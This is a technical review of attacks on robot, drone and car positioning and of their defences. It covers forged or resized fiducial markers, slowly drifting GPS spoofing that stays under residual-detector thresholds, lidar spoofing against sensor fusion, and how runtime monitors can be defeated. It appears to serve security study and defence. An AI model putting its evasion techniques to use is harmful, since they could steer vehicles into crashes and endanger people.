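The most popular fiducial marker systems are AprilTag and ArUco, according to *Investigation of ArUco Marker Placement for Planar Indoor Localization* (Hinderer, Scheffler and Yang, 2025). Both use a square with a black border and a grid of black and white cells inside. The software looks for four-sided outlines in the image and straightens each one as if the camera were directly in front of it. It then reads the cells as ones and zeros and checks the result against a list of valid codes to identify the marker and which way up it is.

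The distance comes from the marker's size in the image. A marker of width *W*, seen from the front at distance *Z*, has an image width of

*w* = *fW*/*Z*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a marker 0.16 m wide and 5 m away appears 32 pixels wide. The software knows *f* and *W*, measures *w* and solves for *Z*. When the camera sees the marker at an angle, the software looks for the position and orientation that best reproduce all four corners. Each corner has two image coordinates, so there are eight measurements for six unknowns. A map of the markers then converts the camera's position relative to the marker into a position in the building.

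Some warehouse robots navigate by such maps. Spot, a four-legged robot, needs a marker at the start of every automatic mission to find its place on the map, according to Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Initialization*. Mateos (2020), in *AprilTags 3D*, used markers to dock robotic boats because docking required an accuracy of 4 cm and the boats' lidar was accurate only to within 10 cm. The landing pad in *Precision Landing of a UAV on a Moving Platform for Outdoor Applications* (2022) has three groups of markers in decreasing sizes because the largest group no longer fits in the camera's view when the drone is below 2 m.

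Mateos's boats detected a printed marker outdoors only 60 per cent of the time because of reflections, so Li's claim that missed and wrong detections normally have no chance of occurring is too optimistic for outdoor use. *BlobBoards* (Pritts, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 74 per cent for AprilTag and 58 per cent for ArUco in its tests.

### Error correction works against dirt

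Spot's markers come from an AprilTag set with 36 cells, in which any two codes differ in at least 11 cells. If dirt or glare changes up to five cells, the reading is still closer to the correct code than to any other, so the software can correct it. The set contains only 587 of the roughly 69 billion possible patterns. If the software corrects up to two cells, a random pattern has about one chance in 44,000 of passing as a marker. Correcting up to five would raise this to about one in 66, which is a reason to correct fewer errors than the code allows.

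An attacker can print a copy of an AprilTag marker. ROS Index's *AprilTag 3*, a directory page for the software, links to ready-made images of the markers, and the April Robotics Laboratory, which developed them, notes that an ordinary printer can produce them. A clean copy has no errors to correct. Error correction also helps an attacker who repaints one marker to look like another. If the two codes differ in 11 cells and the software corrects up to five, the attacker needs to change only six, because the software treats the other five as errors and reads the marker as the second one.

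Schwartz, Geng and colleagues (2021) are right, in *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers*, that a marker's pattern contains nothing to protect it against deliberate changes. They also write that a marker has no room for error-correcting codes, but this overlooks the spacing between valid codes.

### Why a signature would not help much

A warehouse operator could sign a statement such as "marker 17, 0.16 m wide, beside the north door" and print the statement and its digital signature inside the marker. Nobody without the operator's key could then make a valid marker for a new place. But a photocopy contains the same valid signature, so a robot that reads a copy beside the south door will calculate that it is at the north door. An attacker could also move the original there. The signature shows who wrote the statement but not where the marker is now, just as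 a relayed satellite signal stays authentic when it comes from the wrong place. Signing the width doesn't help either, because a copy enlarged to 125 per cent still carries a valid signature for a width of 0.16 m.

The signature would also shorten the range at which a camera can read the marker, since 512 bits need a grid of 23 by 23 cells instead of 6 by 6. On a marker of the same size, each cell would be about a quarter as wide, so the camera would have to read it from about a quarter of the distance.

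### What each kind of tampering changes

The table shows what happens to a robot that is 5 m from a marker on a wall and assumes the marker is 0.16 m wide.

| What the attacker does | Assumption that fails | What the robot computes |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a copy on another wall | Each code appears in only one place | A position 5 m from the original marker |
| Moves the marker 2 m east | The marker is where the map shows it | A position 2 m west of the true one |
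| Turns the marker by 10 degrees | The marker faces the way the map shows | A position about 0.9 m from the true one |
| Replaces it with a copy 0.20 m wide | The marker has the stated width | A distance of 4 m |
| Covers half of it | The camera can see the marker | No position |
| Replaces it with a screen | The pattern stays the same | An error that the attacker can vary |

The enlarged copy in the fourth row has an image width of 1,000 × 0.20/5 = 40 pixels. The software still assumes a width of 0.16 m, so it computes a distance of 1,000 × 0.16/40 = 4 m. In general,

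computed distance = true distance × assumed width/true width.

The enlarged copy at 5 m looks identical to a genuine marker at 4 m from any viewing angle. All four corners therefore fit the wrong position perfectly, and the two surplus measurements do not expose the error, as with a consistent set of false satellite ranges. Boston Dynamics warns customers that printing mistakes can have the same effect, because Spot assumes that every marker is 146 mm wide and will infer a wrong position if one is not.

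A smaller copy of a marker is more dangerous than an enlarged one because it makes a vehicle stop too late rather than too early. If the monitor expects a marker 0.16 m wide and the copy is 0.10 m wide, every computed distance is 1.6 times the true one, and a monitor set to brake 2 m from a dock will brake at 1.25 m. A drone that judges its height from such a copy would come down on the pad too fast.

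A vehicle could notice that the computed distance shrinks by 1.6 m for every metre it drives. An attacker could prevent this by displaying the marker on a screen and resizing it as the vehicle approaches, which would keep the error constant at, say, 1 m. The attacker would then have to track the vehicle's distance, as in a gradual takeover of a satellite receiver.

Covering a marker takes the least skill. In tests by Pritts and colleagues, no AprilTag or ArUco markers were detected when half of each was covered. Their own design, a dense field of blurred dots, still worked 69 per cent of the time, but it matches the dots using learned descriptors, which makes it less suitable as an input for a monitor. In Mateos's river test, a reflection covering a quarter of the marker prevented its detection, and the boats needed five attempts on average to connect. A drone with a low battery may not have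 time to back off and try again as a boat can.

### Little evidence from real vehicles

There appears to be no public record of anyone misleading a landing drone or a warehouse vehicle with a false marker, and no published test of a physical copy on either. Schwartz and colleagues found no research on manipulating fiducial markers when they looked in 2021. In January 2026, FIRST's *Team Update 05*, a rule change for a robotics contest, listed imitating the field's AprilTags as an example of interfering with remote sensing. The organisers evidently think it could work, but the document includes no case of it happening.

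The closest experiment is a simulation in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023). A drone had to follow a moving vehicle carrying an ArUco marker and, in a second task, land on the marker. The simulated attacker shifted and resized the marker in the camera images and altered the satellite and inertial data to match. The drone strayed up to 3 m off course when following the vehicle and ended up 1 m from the marker when landing. Two anomaly detectors, one based on residuals and one on a neural network, raised alarms about 1 per cent of the time, which was also their false-alarm rate.

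When the attacker altered only the images, the detectors did much better. In one of the two tasks, the residual detector raised an alarm 79 per cent of the time at a deviation of 0.4 m and every time at 0.6 m. This is encouraging because an attacker who can only print markers can't alter the drone's other sensor data.

But the result may not carry over to a marker that someone has physically moved. The drone actually flies towards the moved marker, so its camera and motion sensors agree. Detecting the change would require separate information about where the marker should be, which a drone landing on a moving vehicle may not have. Khazraei and colleagues also assume, as is common in this field, that the error in the camera's position estimate stays within a fixed bound. A resized marker violates this assumption, which a monitor would also rely on.

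Given the geometry, a false marker almost certainly produces a false position. It is still unclear how often a complete vehicle, with its other sensors and checks, would act on that position.

### Maps and neighbouring markers

A surveyed map limits where each marker may appear. Hinderer and colleagues put markers on a ceiling and measured the position of every corner. A robot can keep track of its position between markers by measuring its own movement. If it knows its position to within half a metre, it can reject a marker that implies a position 10 m away, but an attacker can still introduce errors of less than half a metre.

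This check needs a trusted starting position, which Spot gets from a marker. It also needs a map from a separate survey. ArUco software can build a map from the camera's own images, but that map would include any false marker already in place.

A robot that sees several markers can check them against one another. Hinderer and colleagues' software repeatedly computes a position from a few randomly chosen corners and keeps the position that agrees with the most corners. If the robot sees five markers and someone has moved one, the software keeps the position that fits the 16 correct corners and rejects the four false ones. If someone has moved three of them by the same distance in the same direction, the 12 false corners outnumber the eight correct ones, and the software keeps a false position. The team tested accuracy but did not try any attacks.

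An attacker would need time and a ladder to move several ceiling markers precisely. A landing pad is easier to fake because all its markers are on one surface, and the markers in an enlarged copy of the whole pad are consistent with one another. Schwartz and colleagues suggest checking that a marker's expected neighbours are nearby, which would catch a single forged marker but not a copied pad.

### Markers that change or are hard to copy

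In Li's proposal, a bus displays an AprilTag on its roof so that cameras at an intersection can locate it. If the cameras detect the same marker on two vehicles, they alert the bus, which switches to a new marker and sends them the new code. An attacker could watch the bus and copy the new marker, so Li suggests setting in advance the exact moment when the bus switches markers and the cameras take the picture.

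The idea resembles the random changes in lidar and radar signals. It works only if the cameras take the picture before the attacker's screen can change. A screen that refreshes 60 times per second needs up to 17 milliseconds to start showing a new image, so the cameras would have a short but usable window. The bus's screen would have to be faster, and the cameras would need synchronised clocks and a secure radio link. Li reports no experiments. On a landing pad, the method would not reveal that someone had moved the genuine screen.

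Mateos showed that a robot can change the marker on its screen without disturbing the position that other robots compute from it. The robots, which were boats, used these changes to pass on instructions, such as to connect in a line. Mateos describes no check on who is displaying the marker, so a screen on another boat could presumably give the same instruction.

Schwartz and colleagues propose markers made of tiny liquid-crystal spheres that reflect only a narrow band of wavelengths, with one direction of circular polarisation. The band can lie outside the visible range. A robot with two cameras behind different polarising filters can subtract one image from the other to isolate the marker from the background. An ordinary printer cannot reproduce this reflection. The spheres also settle in a random arrangement that even the manufacturer can't repeat, so each marker has a unique pattern.

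But the fingerprint is visible only from close up. From several metres away, a robot sees only the overall pattern, which someone with the right production equipment could imitate. Schwartz and colleagues suggest periodically sending a robot to inspect the markers closely, but a forgery would stay in place until the next inspection. They also plan to apply the marker as a coating that nobody can remove intact, but an attacker could still move the whole object it coats, such as a landing pad. At the time of the paper, they had made readable test patterns but had not systematically studied how well mobile robots could read them over long distances.

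A newer design from Arizona State University is also meant to provide tamper resistance and identity checks for drone landing. Its licensing notice, Skysong Innovations' *Enhancing Urban UAV Operations with Multi-Dimensional Fiducial Markers* (2025), mentions field tests but gives no results, so there is little basis for judging the design.

### Keeping people away from the markers

Li considers false markers an unlikely problem in closed warehouses, where the operator controls every marker. This seems right for outsiders, since a locked door keeps them from copying, moving or covering the markers. It does not stop an employee or a contractor, or prevent accidents such as a forklift knocking a marker out of place. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot may be unable to repeat a recorded mission if its markers have moved. A delivery drone's printed landing pad in a customer's front garden has no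 locked door to protect it, so any passer-by can photograph the pad or drag it closer to the road.

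## Cross-checking one sensor against others

To detect that someone has dragged its landing pad towards the road, a drone could compare the position it computes from the pad's marker with its position from satellite navigation. If the two differ by more than their normal errors, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which.

When two sensors disagree, a monitor can sometimes act safely without determining which is right. If lidar puts an obstacle at 20 m and radar puts it at 35 m, the car can brake for the shorter distance, at the risk of stopping needlessly if the lidar is wrong. Conflicting positions offer no equivalent cautious choice. If a drone's satellite position is 30 m north of its camera position, the monitor can flag that the drone may have left its permitted area, but the fallback controller still needs the correct position to choose which way to fly back.

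### Outvoting false readings

Outvoting *f* false sensors takes 2*f* + 1 sensors that measure the same quantity, because the correct ones must outnumber the false ones. Real sensors never agree exactly, so a vote also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) has each sensor report an interval that contains the true value as long as the sensor works. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are false, the true value lies in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. Marzullo's method returns the range between the smallest and largest values that lie in at least that many intervals.

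Suppose an obstacle is 20 m away. Radar reports 19.5 to 20.5 m, a stereo camera reports 18 to 22 m, and the method allows for one false sensor among the three.

| Lidar reading | Radar reading | Fused interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19.8–20.2 m (correct) | 19.5–20.5 m | 19.5–20.5 m |
| 34.8–35.2 m | 19.5–20.5 m | 19.5–20.5 m |
| 21.6–22.0 m | 19.5–20.5 m | 19.5–22.0 m |
| 18.0–18.4 m | 19.5–20.5 m | 18.0–20.5 m |
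| 34.8–35.2 m | 34.5–35.5 m (also false) | 34.8–35.2 m |

A monitor that brakes based on the lower end of the fused interval is safe in the first four rows. The false lidar can make it brake up to 1.5 m early, but never too late. In the last row, two of the three sensors give false readings, and the fused interval no longer contains the true distance. Marzullo also treats any sensor whose interval does not touch the fused interval as faulty and rejects it. In this row, that rule would reject the cameras, the only correct sensor left.

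*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the fused interval always contains the true value if no more than *f* sensors are false. Rushby also describes a weakness of the method, which is that a small change in one reading can make the result jump. If the lidar in the example reports 22.1 to 22.5 m, its interval misses the cameras' and the result is 19.5 to 20.5 m. If the lidar's interval shifts 0.2 m closer, it overlaps theirs and the upper end of the result jumps to 22 m. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the controls to the machine, and recommends a later method that avoids the jump by returning a slightly wider interval.

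With only 2*f* + 1 sensors, the result can also be wider than any correct sensor's interval. Marzullo shows that using more than 3*f* sensors prevents this, so a designer who wants a usefully narrow result despite one false sensor needs four sensors.

The false readings in the third and fourth rows work best for an attacker who knows where the cameras' interval ends. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee argue in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* that an attacker needs such knowledge to stay undetected. Their later *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* considers sensors that share a data line on which every message reaches every device, so a compromised sensor could read the others' messages before sending its own. An attacker with a roadside laser has no access to that line but can measure the true distance and estimate the rest.

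### Voting with sensors that measure different things

Most vehicles do not carry three sensors for every quantity. They carry a mixture, such as a satellite receiver and wheel sensors, whose readings are linked by the laws of motion. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a mixture can tolerate. They describe the machine by

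*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*),

where *x* is the state, such as position and speed, and *y* contains the sensor readings. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes, and *C* what each sensor measures. The attack *e* can add anything to the readings of up to *f* sensors and nothing to the rest.

The state is observable if the readings over time fit only one state. Fawzi and colleagues' condition amounts to requiring that the state stays observable after any 2*f* sensors are removed. To see why, suppose that two different states would produce different readings in only 2*f* sensors. An attacker could falsify *f* of these sensors to match the wrong state, while the other *f* match the true one. The same readings would appear if the wrong state were true and the attacker had falsified the other *f*, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart. *Event-Triggered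 State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) also points out that the condition cannot hold if half or more of the sensors are false.

For almost all choices of *A* and *C*, a system can tolerate as many false sensors as this limit allows, such as two out of five. Vehicles are among the exceptions. A delivery robot might have three sources of position (satellites, lidar with a map, and printed markers) and two wheel sensors that measure speed. The wheel readings can't reveal a constant error in position, so the robot can detect one only by comparing its three position sources, and it tolerates one false sensor. With two position sources and three wheel sensors, it would tolerate none.

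Finding the false sensors is computationally hard in general, because the number of combinations doubles with each added sensor. Fawzi and colleagues give a faster method that works under a stricter condition. The speed matters for a power grid, but a robot with five sensors has only 32 combinations to try. The theory also assumes exact readings, which is a more serious limit for vehicles. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) extends it to noisy sensors, where an attacker can hide a small error in the noise.

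### Residual tests and slow drift

A Kalman filter can compare different kinds of sensor continuously. It predicts the next satellite measurement from its last estimate and the motion that the on-board sensors have recorded, and then computes the residual, the measured value minus the predicted one. A detector adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its normal variance:

*q* = Σ *rᵢ*²/*σᵢ*².

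It raises an alarm if *q* exceeds a threshold that noise alone would rarely reach. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement, a step that an attacker can exploit.

Suppose that a filter receives one position per second and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards it. Residuals normally vary by about 1 m, and the alarm is set at 5 m. A sudden jump of 10 m sets it off. If the false position instead drifts by 0.1 m per second, the residual grows only until each correction equals the drift, which happens at

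0.1 m ÷ 0.1 = 1 m.

After five minutes, the false position is 30 m from the true one and the estimate is about 1 m behind it, but the average residual is still 1 m.

A detector can do better by combining many residuals. Over 100 seconds, random noise averages out to about 0.1 m, so a steady 1 m residual stands out. But many filters also estimate the errors of their own inertial sensors. Such a filter can treat a steady residual as the result of an accelerometer reading slightly too high, and adjust the calibration until the residual shrinks. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues describe in *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers* how an attacker would exploit this by starting with very small errors and increasing them gradually.

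### How long inertial sensors can be trusted

Cross-checks usually compare other sensors against inertial sensors because inertial sensors need no outside signal. A computer estimates position by adding the movements they measure to a known starting point. However, in 2017 Timothy Trippel and co-workers used sound to make cheap accelerometers register false movements. The sound has to be strong at the sensor, which is hard to achieve from far away.

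Their own errors are the greater problem. An accelerometer with a constant error *b*, called a bias, produces a position error of

½*bt*²

after *t* seconds. A bias of one thousandth of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is enough to move the computed position by 18 m in one minute. A tilt error of only 0.06 degrees has the same effect, because the computer then mistakes a small part of gravity for forward acceleration.

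| Accelerometer bias | Error after 10 s | After 60 s | After 300 s | Time to reach 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 *g* | 0.5 m | 18 m | 440 m | 45 s |
| 0.00001 *g* | 0.5 cm | 18 cm | 4.4 m | 7.5 min |

The table shows how long a vehicle can navigate by inertial sensors alone after rejecting the satellite signals. It also shows how fast a false position can drift without being noticed, because a false track that accelerates away by less than the possible bias looks the same as the bias. *Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) calls the general-purpose sensors in mobile devices unsuitable for navigation when satellite signals are unavailable. A car can do better with its wheel sensors, whose errors grow with distance rather than with the square of time.

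Inertial sensors also measure only changes, so they can't reveal a spoofed position if the spoofing began before the vehicle switched on and the offset stays constant. Inertial monitors therefore need a trustworthy starting position.

### Three inertial monitors

Tanıl and colleagues studied a Boeing 747 on its final approach. Gusts and the autopilot's corrections constantly move the aircraft slightly, and the inertial sensors register each movement at once. A spoofer who does not reproduce these movements in the false signal leaves residuals. The team simulated a worst-case attacker with full knowledge of the sensors' error statistics, and calculated the sequence of false measurements most likely to cause an altitude error of more than 10 m without triggering an alarm.

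If the attacker also knew the aircraft's position perfectly and without delay, the probability of success stayed below one in ten million for attacks shorter than 135 seconds. It approached one when the attack lasted about three and a half minutes, because the false altitude could drift more slowly. But an altitude-tracking error of more than 4 mm kept the probability below one in a billion, and Tanıl and colleagues think no existing laser, radar or camera could realistically track an aircraft that accurately.

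This is a strong result for an airliner whose accelerometers had a bias of 0.00001 *g*, as in the lower row of the table, and whose receivers measured the phase of the radio wave, which is precise to millimetres. The study treated the tracking error as random from one moment to the next. An error that changed slowly would resemble a slow drift and might reveal less.

Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022), in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, applied the same principle to a car in Austin, Texas, using bumps in the road instead of gusts. A bump lifts the antenna by a few centimetres, which the inertial sensors measure but a distant attacker cannot predict. Over two seconds, the detector adds up the mismatches between the measured wave phase and the phase predicted from the inertial data.

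The team altered its recorded data because broadcasting false signals in a city would have been illegal. It gave the filter genuine satellite measurements from a slightly different moment, so they were consistent with one another but did not match the bumps. The time shifts were 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, and the smallest moved the position by half a metre in ten seconds. The detector caught all three attacks within one second with an industrial inertial sensor and within two seconds with a consumer sensor. Clements and colleagues cite earlier methods that took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 m/s, or three minutes with cheap sensors.

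The threshold was the highest value that the detector reached on the same drive without an attack, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about other roads. The threshold had to be much higher among tall buildings, where reflected signals disturb the phase. At that setting, the industrial sensor would have missed the smallest attack and the consumer sensor would have caught only the largest. The attack also began just as the car pulled away from a traffic light. The test has much less to compare when a car is parked, because there are no bumps.

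Honeywell's monitor is closer to everyday use. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) describes how the monitor leaves out one satellite at a time and checks the residuals of the rest. If leaving out a single satellite restores agreement, that satellite is probably faulty. If the remaining satellites disagree with the inertial prediction whichever one is left out, several signals must be false, and the system navigates by inertial sensors alone. Its stated error bounds grow until it classifies the attack as over and returns to using satellites.

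Honeywell tested the monitor in simulation, following an industry standard that defines three kinds of false track.

| How the false track departs from the true one | Result |
|---|---|
| Jumps sideways by 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) | Meets the 99 per cent requirement |
| Suddenly differs in speed by about 50 m/s | Meets the 99 per cent requirement |
| Accelerates away gradually | 93 per cent, so Honeywell makes no claim |

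These claims cover large errors, since a speed difference of 50 m/s puts the false position 15 km off after five minutes. Smaller differences are sometimes detectable, depending on their direction and timing. The gradual case most resembles the slow takeover of a receiver, and even there the 93 per cent figure is for fairly large accelerations. The results differ from those of the other two studies partly because this version of the monitor uses only pseudoranges, which are far coarser than carrier-phase measurements.

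### When the fused position follows the attacker

Self-driving cars usually combine satellite, lidar and inertial data into one position. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that GPS spoofing alone could still make that position wrong in fusion software of the kind that companies use in their cars. Theirs was the first test of the general belief among engineers that combining these sensors could defeat GPS spoofing. *Security Vulnerability in Self Driving Cars Unveils Achilles Heel of Sensor Fusion* (2020), from the team's university, UCI, calls the weakness a "take-over vulnerability" that could cause serious accidents.

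One false input can dominate a filter's position estimate when the other sensor becomes less precise. In a simplified example, the lidar position normally varies by 0.1 m and the satellite position by 0.3 m, and the filter weights each by the inverse square of its variation. The satellite position gets a tenth of the weight, so a false offset of 1 m moves the estimate by 0.1 m. On a stretch of road with few landmarks, the lidar position may vary by 0.6 m. The satellite position then gets 80 per cent of the weight, and the same offset moves the estimate by 0.8 m. When the landmarks return, the correct lidar position is eight times its normal variation away from the estimate, and a filter that discards outliers may reject it.

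The attacker only needs to be transmitting when the weak moment comes and does not have to cause it. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) followed up this work by studying how the car's own movement affects such attacks. Its scenarios include cruising at high speed, accelerating from a standstill, and slowing down and speeding up again in a turn.

Fusion can fail in the same way when the attacker deceives the lidar. Nagata and colleagues designed the D-SLAMSpoof attack for places with many distinctive shapes, where a fixed false wall has little effect. Their false wall is shaped to pull the position estimate in one direction and moves back and forth so that the errors add up. In simulated drives across a university campus, the attack caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for a fixed wall. It succeeded almost every time in indoor tests with a real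 laser and an older VLP-16 lidar. Two of the three positioning programs in these tests already combined lidar with inertial data.

The team's defence uses inertial or wheel sensors to keep a separate estimate of the vehicle's motion that the lidar cannot influence. It compares the direction and speed of this estimate with those of the lidar position. If they differ too much, the system discards the lidar position and continues without it. After the attack, it restarts the lidar positioning and joins the new track to the old one. In simulation, 96 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it detected 97 per cent of the attacks.

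The same kind of sensor therefore failed when its readings were fused with others to estimate position, but worked as a separate check. This is a good reason to keep a monitor's check outside the filter it is checking. The numbers are less certain, because the attacker in these tests did not try to evade the defence by moving the position more slowly, and because Nagata and colleagues admit that the defence's settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

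Liu and Papadimitratos add another outside reference by comparing the satellite position with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks. Their detector uses inertial data to fill the gaps between these positions. They tested it on data from the earlier work on attacking fusion and on Android phones during real attacks at the Jammertest 2024 field trial. At a low false-alarm rate, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with.

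### Sensors that only seem independent

All these checks depend on an attacker reaching one source and not the other, and using separate devices does not guarantee that. Marzullo requires sensors that fail independently, and Liu and Papadimitratos assume that the network positions and inertial data stay correct while the satellite signals are false.

An inertial unit that constantly corrects itself with satellite data is the most common example. After a slow takeover, its position, speed and calibration are all wrong, and it carries these errors forward if it starts coasting. A speed error of 0.1 m/s alone adds another 30 m of position error in five minutes. A designer can avoid this by keeping a second inertial estimate that takes no satellite corrections, or only authenticated ones, although this estimate will drift as the table above shows.

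Different sensors can also depend on the same clock. Mobile-phone base stations commonly get their time from satellites, so wide-area interference could also affect phone-network positions calculated from the stations' timing. Inside a vehicle, false satellite time can put the wrong time stamp on correct data. At 30 m/s, a 0.1-second error shifts a camera image by 3 m relative to the lidar scan, so the two sensors appear to disagree even though neither has been spoofed.

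Two sensors can agree on a wrong position because they use the same map. If someone surveyed a warehouse after a marker had moved, both the marker map and a lidar map tied to it contain the error. The detector in Austin relies instead on a second receiver at a known place nearby, which Clements and colleagues assume the attack does not reach.

If false pulses hide a lorry from both layers of Perception Simplex, comparing their lists of obstacles won't reveal the error. The second algorithm provides no independent evidence that the laser echo is real. A designer should therefore count the signals that an attacker would have to falsify, not the devices or programs that use them. By that count, the two GPS systems that a KLM crew lost near Schiphol were one source, because both relied on GPS signals.

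### What to do when sensors disagree

A monitor that detects a disagreement between sensors can widen its margins, drop a sensor, coast or stop. An attacker who knows which response it will make can cause a disagreement to trigger that response.

The mildest response is to widen the margins. In the interval example, the car acts on the lower end of the fused interval, so one false sensor can make it brake at most 1.5 m early. If the car instead braked whenever any sensor reported danger, the same attacker could stop it with a phantom obstacle at 5 m. But the vote needs enough working sensors, and in dense fog the car may have to trust its radar alone or drive very slowly.

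Dropping the sensor that disagrees with the others restores normal operation, provided that sensor is the false one. An attacker can sometimes get a correct sensor dropped instead, as in the last row of the interval table and in the filter example. Dropping a sensor also leaves the monitor able to tolerate fewer further attacks. With three sensors, it can tolerate one false one. If an attacker jams one of the three and spoofs another, the monitor can ignore the jammed sensor but cannot tell which of the remaining two is false. Tolerating one jammed and one spoofed sensor takes four sensors, because three must remain after the jammed one is dropped. Tolerating two spoofed sensors takes five.

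The monitor also has to decide when to start trusting a dropped sensor again. In Austin, the mismatch rose sharply after the attack ended, because the false signals had shifted the estimate and the genuine ones no longer matched it. A detector that missed a slow attack could therefore raise its first alarm when the genuine signals return, and reject them. An attacker could cause this by switching off the transmitter. Comparing the positions before and after the jump with a source outside the filter would help the monitor avoid this.

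Coasting keeps the vehicle moving without the suspect signal, but only for a limited time. A drone with an accelerometer bias of 0.001 *g* and 10 m to spare has about 45 seconds, or less if its position is already off. An attacker can continue the attack until that time runs out. Honeywell tested attacks of up to an hour and found that in long attacks the coasted position eventually becomes unusable, although the monitor can still detect spoofing. The fallback must therefore get the vehicle to a place where it no longer needs the position before the coasting time runs out.

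If a machine can stop when its sensors disagree, it no longer has to rely on the disputed one. A delivery robot can wait on the pavement until someone checks it, but then anyone with a suitable transmitter can halt it there. A drone can land immediately, but an attacker who triggers the alarm chooses when it lands, and therefore whether it comes down in a field or on a road.

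## Whether the weak link moves from learned perception to signals

Engineers add a runtime monitor to a drone because they cannot verify its neural networks. But an attacker could make the drone land on a road by disrupting one of its sensors, without touching those networks. The monitor may have removed the drone's weakest point, or only moved it from the networks to the sensor signals.

### The case for each side

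Designers of verified safety layers point to how few assumptions they need. Perception Simplex, by Bansal and colleagues, needs only three constraints on the lidar data, and nobody can write a comparable list for a large neural network. Two of the constraints concern the returning beams and the ground point. The third requires an obstacle to be wide enough for a beam to hit, and 17 cm is enough at 75 m with the lidar in Waymo's recordings.

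The proof also holds regardless of why the learned detector missed an obstacle, so it covers a sticker that fools the network as well as an ordinary mistake. This makes a verified monitor a security measure too, because below the speed limit, an attacker who can only hide a stationary obstacle from the network cannot cause a collision with it.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, point out that manufacturers protect steering and brakes heavily but examine sensors much less, although safety logic relies on their inputs. A false input can cause a dangerous decision even when every protected part works correctly. They argue that engineers should treat a lidar as a computer that someone may have compromised, not as a trusted measuring device.

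Both sides can be right, because the designers prove a guarantee that depends on assumptions about the sensors, and the researchers show that those assumptions can fail. In practice, they disagree about how often the assumptions fail and whether learned perception fails at the same time.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that learned perception misses one hazard in 10,000 and that the monitor independently misses one in 100,000. Both then miss the same hazard once in a billion. These numbers are invented to show the structure of the argument. If an attack disables the monitor for a share *a* of the operating time, the probability that both fail is

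(1 − *a*)*pm* + *aq*,

where *p* and *m* are the normal failure probabilities of learned perception and the monitor, and *q* is the probability that learned perception fails during the attack. The table uses an *a* of one thousandth.

| Situation | Learned perception alone fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Attack disables only the monitor | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
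| Same attack, timed for the moments when learned perception fails | 1 in 10,000 | up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Attack blinds a sensor that both use | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 1,000 |

In the second row, the monitor still makes the machine a thousand times safer than it would be with learned perception alone. But attacks now cause about 99 per cent of the remaining joint failures, so cutting the monitor's random failures to a tenth would barely change the total. In that sense, the weak link has moved from learned perception to signals.

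In the last row, the monitor achieves almost nothing. The attack would have blinded learned perception anyway, so the monitor doesn't make matters worse, but its low random failure rate is no longer a good measure of the machine's safety. Bansal and colleagues give a formula for the similar case of a software component that feeds both layers. If the learned detector has failed along with that component, the probability of a system failure is *f*₁*f*₃ instead of zero, where *f*₁ is the chance that the detector's fault reaches the planner and *f*₃ is the chance that the component's fault reaches the safety layer. For a lidar whose points an attacker has removed, both chances would be close to one.

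The third row shows why even separate sensors may not be enough. An attacker could disable the monitor just as learned perception fails, either by waiting at a place where it is known to fail or by causing the failure with a printed pattern. *SoK* simulated a combined attack of this kind, in which an infrared laser aimed at the camera and false pulses sent to the lidar made both sensors report the same phantom object.

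Attacks can cause most joint failures even if they take up very little operating time. An attack that affects only the monitor causes as many joint failures as chance does once it lasts about five minutes in a year of continuous operation. If it affects a shared sensor, 0.03 seconds is enough. Near a conflict zone, satellite navigation can easily be under attack more than a thousandth of the time. The lidar attacks described earlier were all experiments, so the share is probably far smaller for most cars today, but it could rise quickly if someone started selling a convenient attack device.

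### Printed patterns against cars and drones on sale

Attacks on learned perception often look more reliable in papers than they are on products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published methods of hiding traffic signs with stickers. They designed the stickers using public neural networks and tried them on four recent car models from best-selling brands. They tested 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign, three times each.

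Two combinations succeeded every time and 28 never did. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, but no attack worked on that car's recognition of speed limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for attacks transferred to other networks. One method had a published transfer rate of 89.8 per cent and failed on all four cars. Each combination was run only three times, at only 8 km/h, but the results show fairly clearly that a published attack may work every time on one function of one car and never on another function or car.

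Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars remembered signs by location. When the team showed them a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the cars still reacted as they passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of success at each, it hides the sign only 35 per cent of the time. An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once, so a 10 per cent chance at each moment gives it a 65 per cent chance overall.

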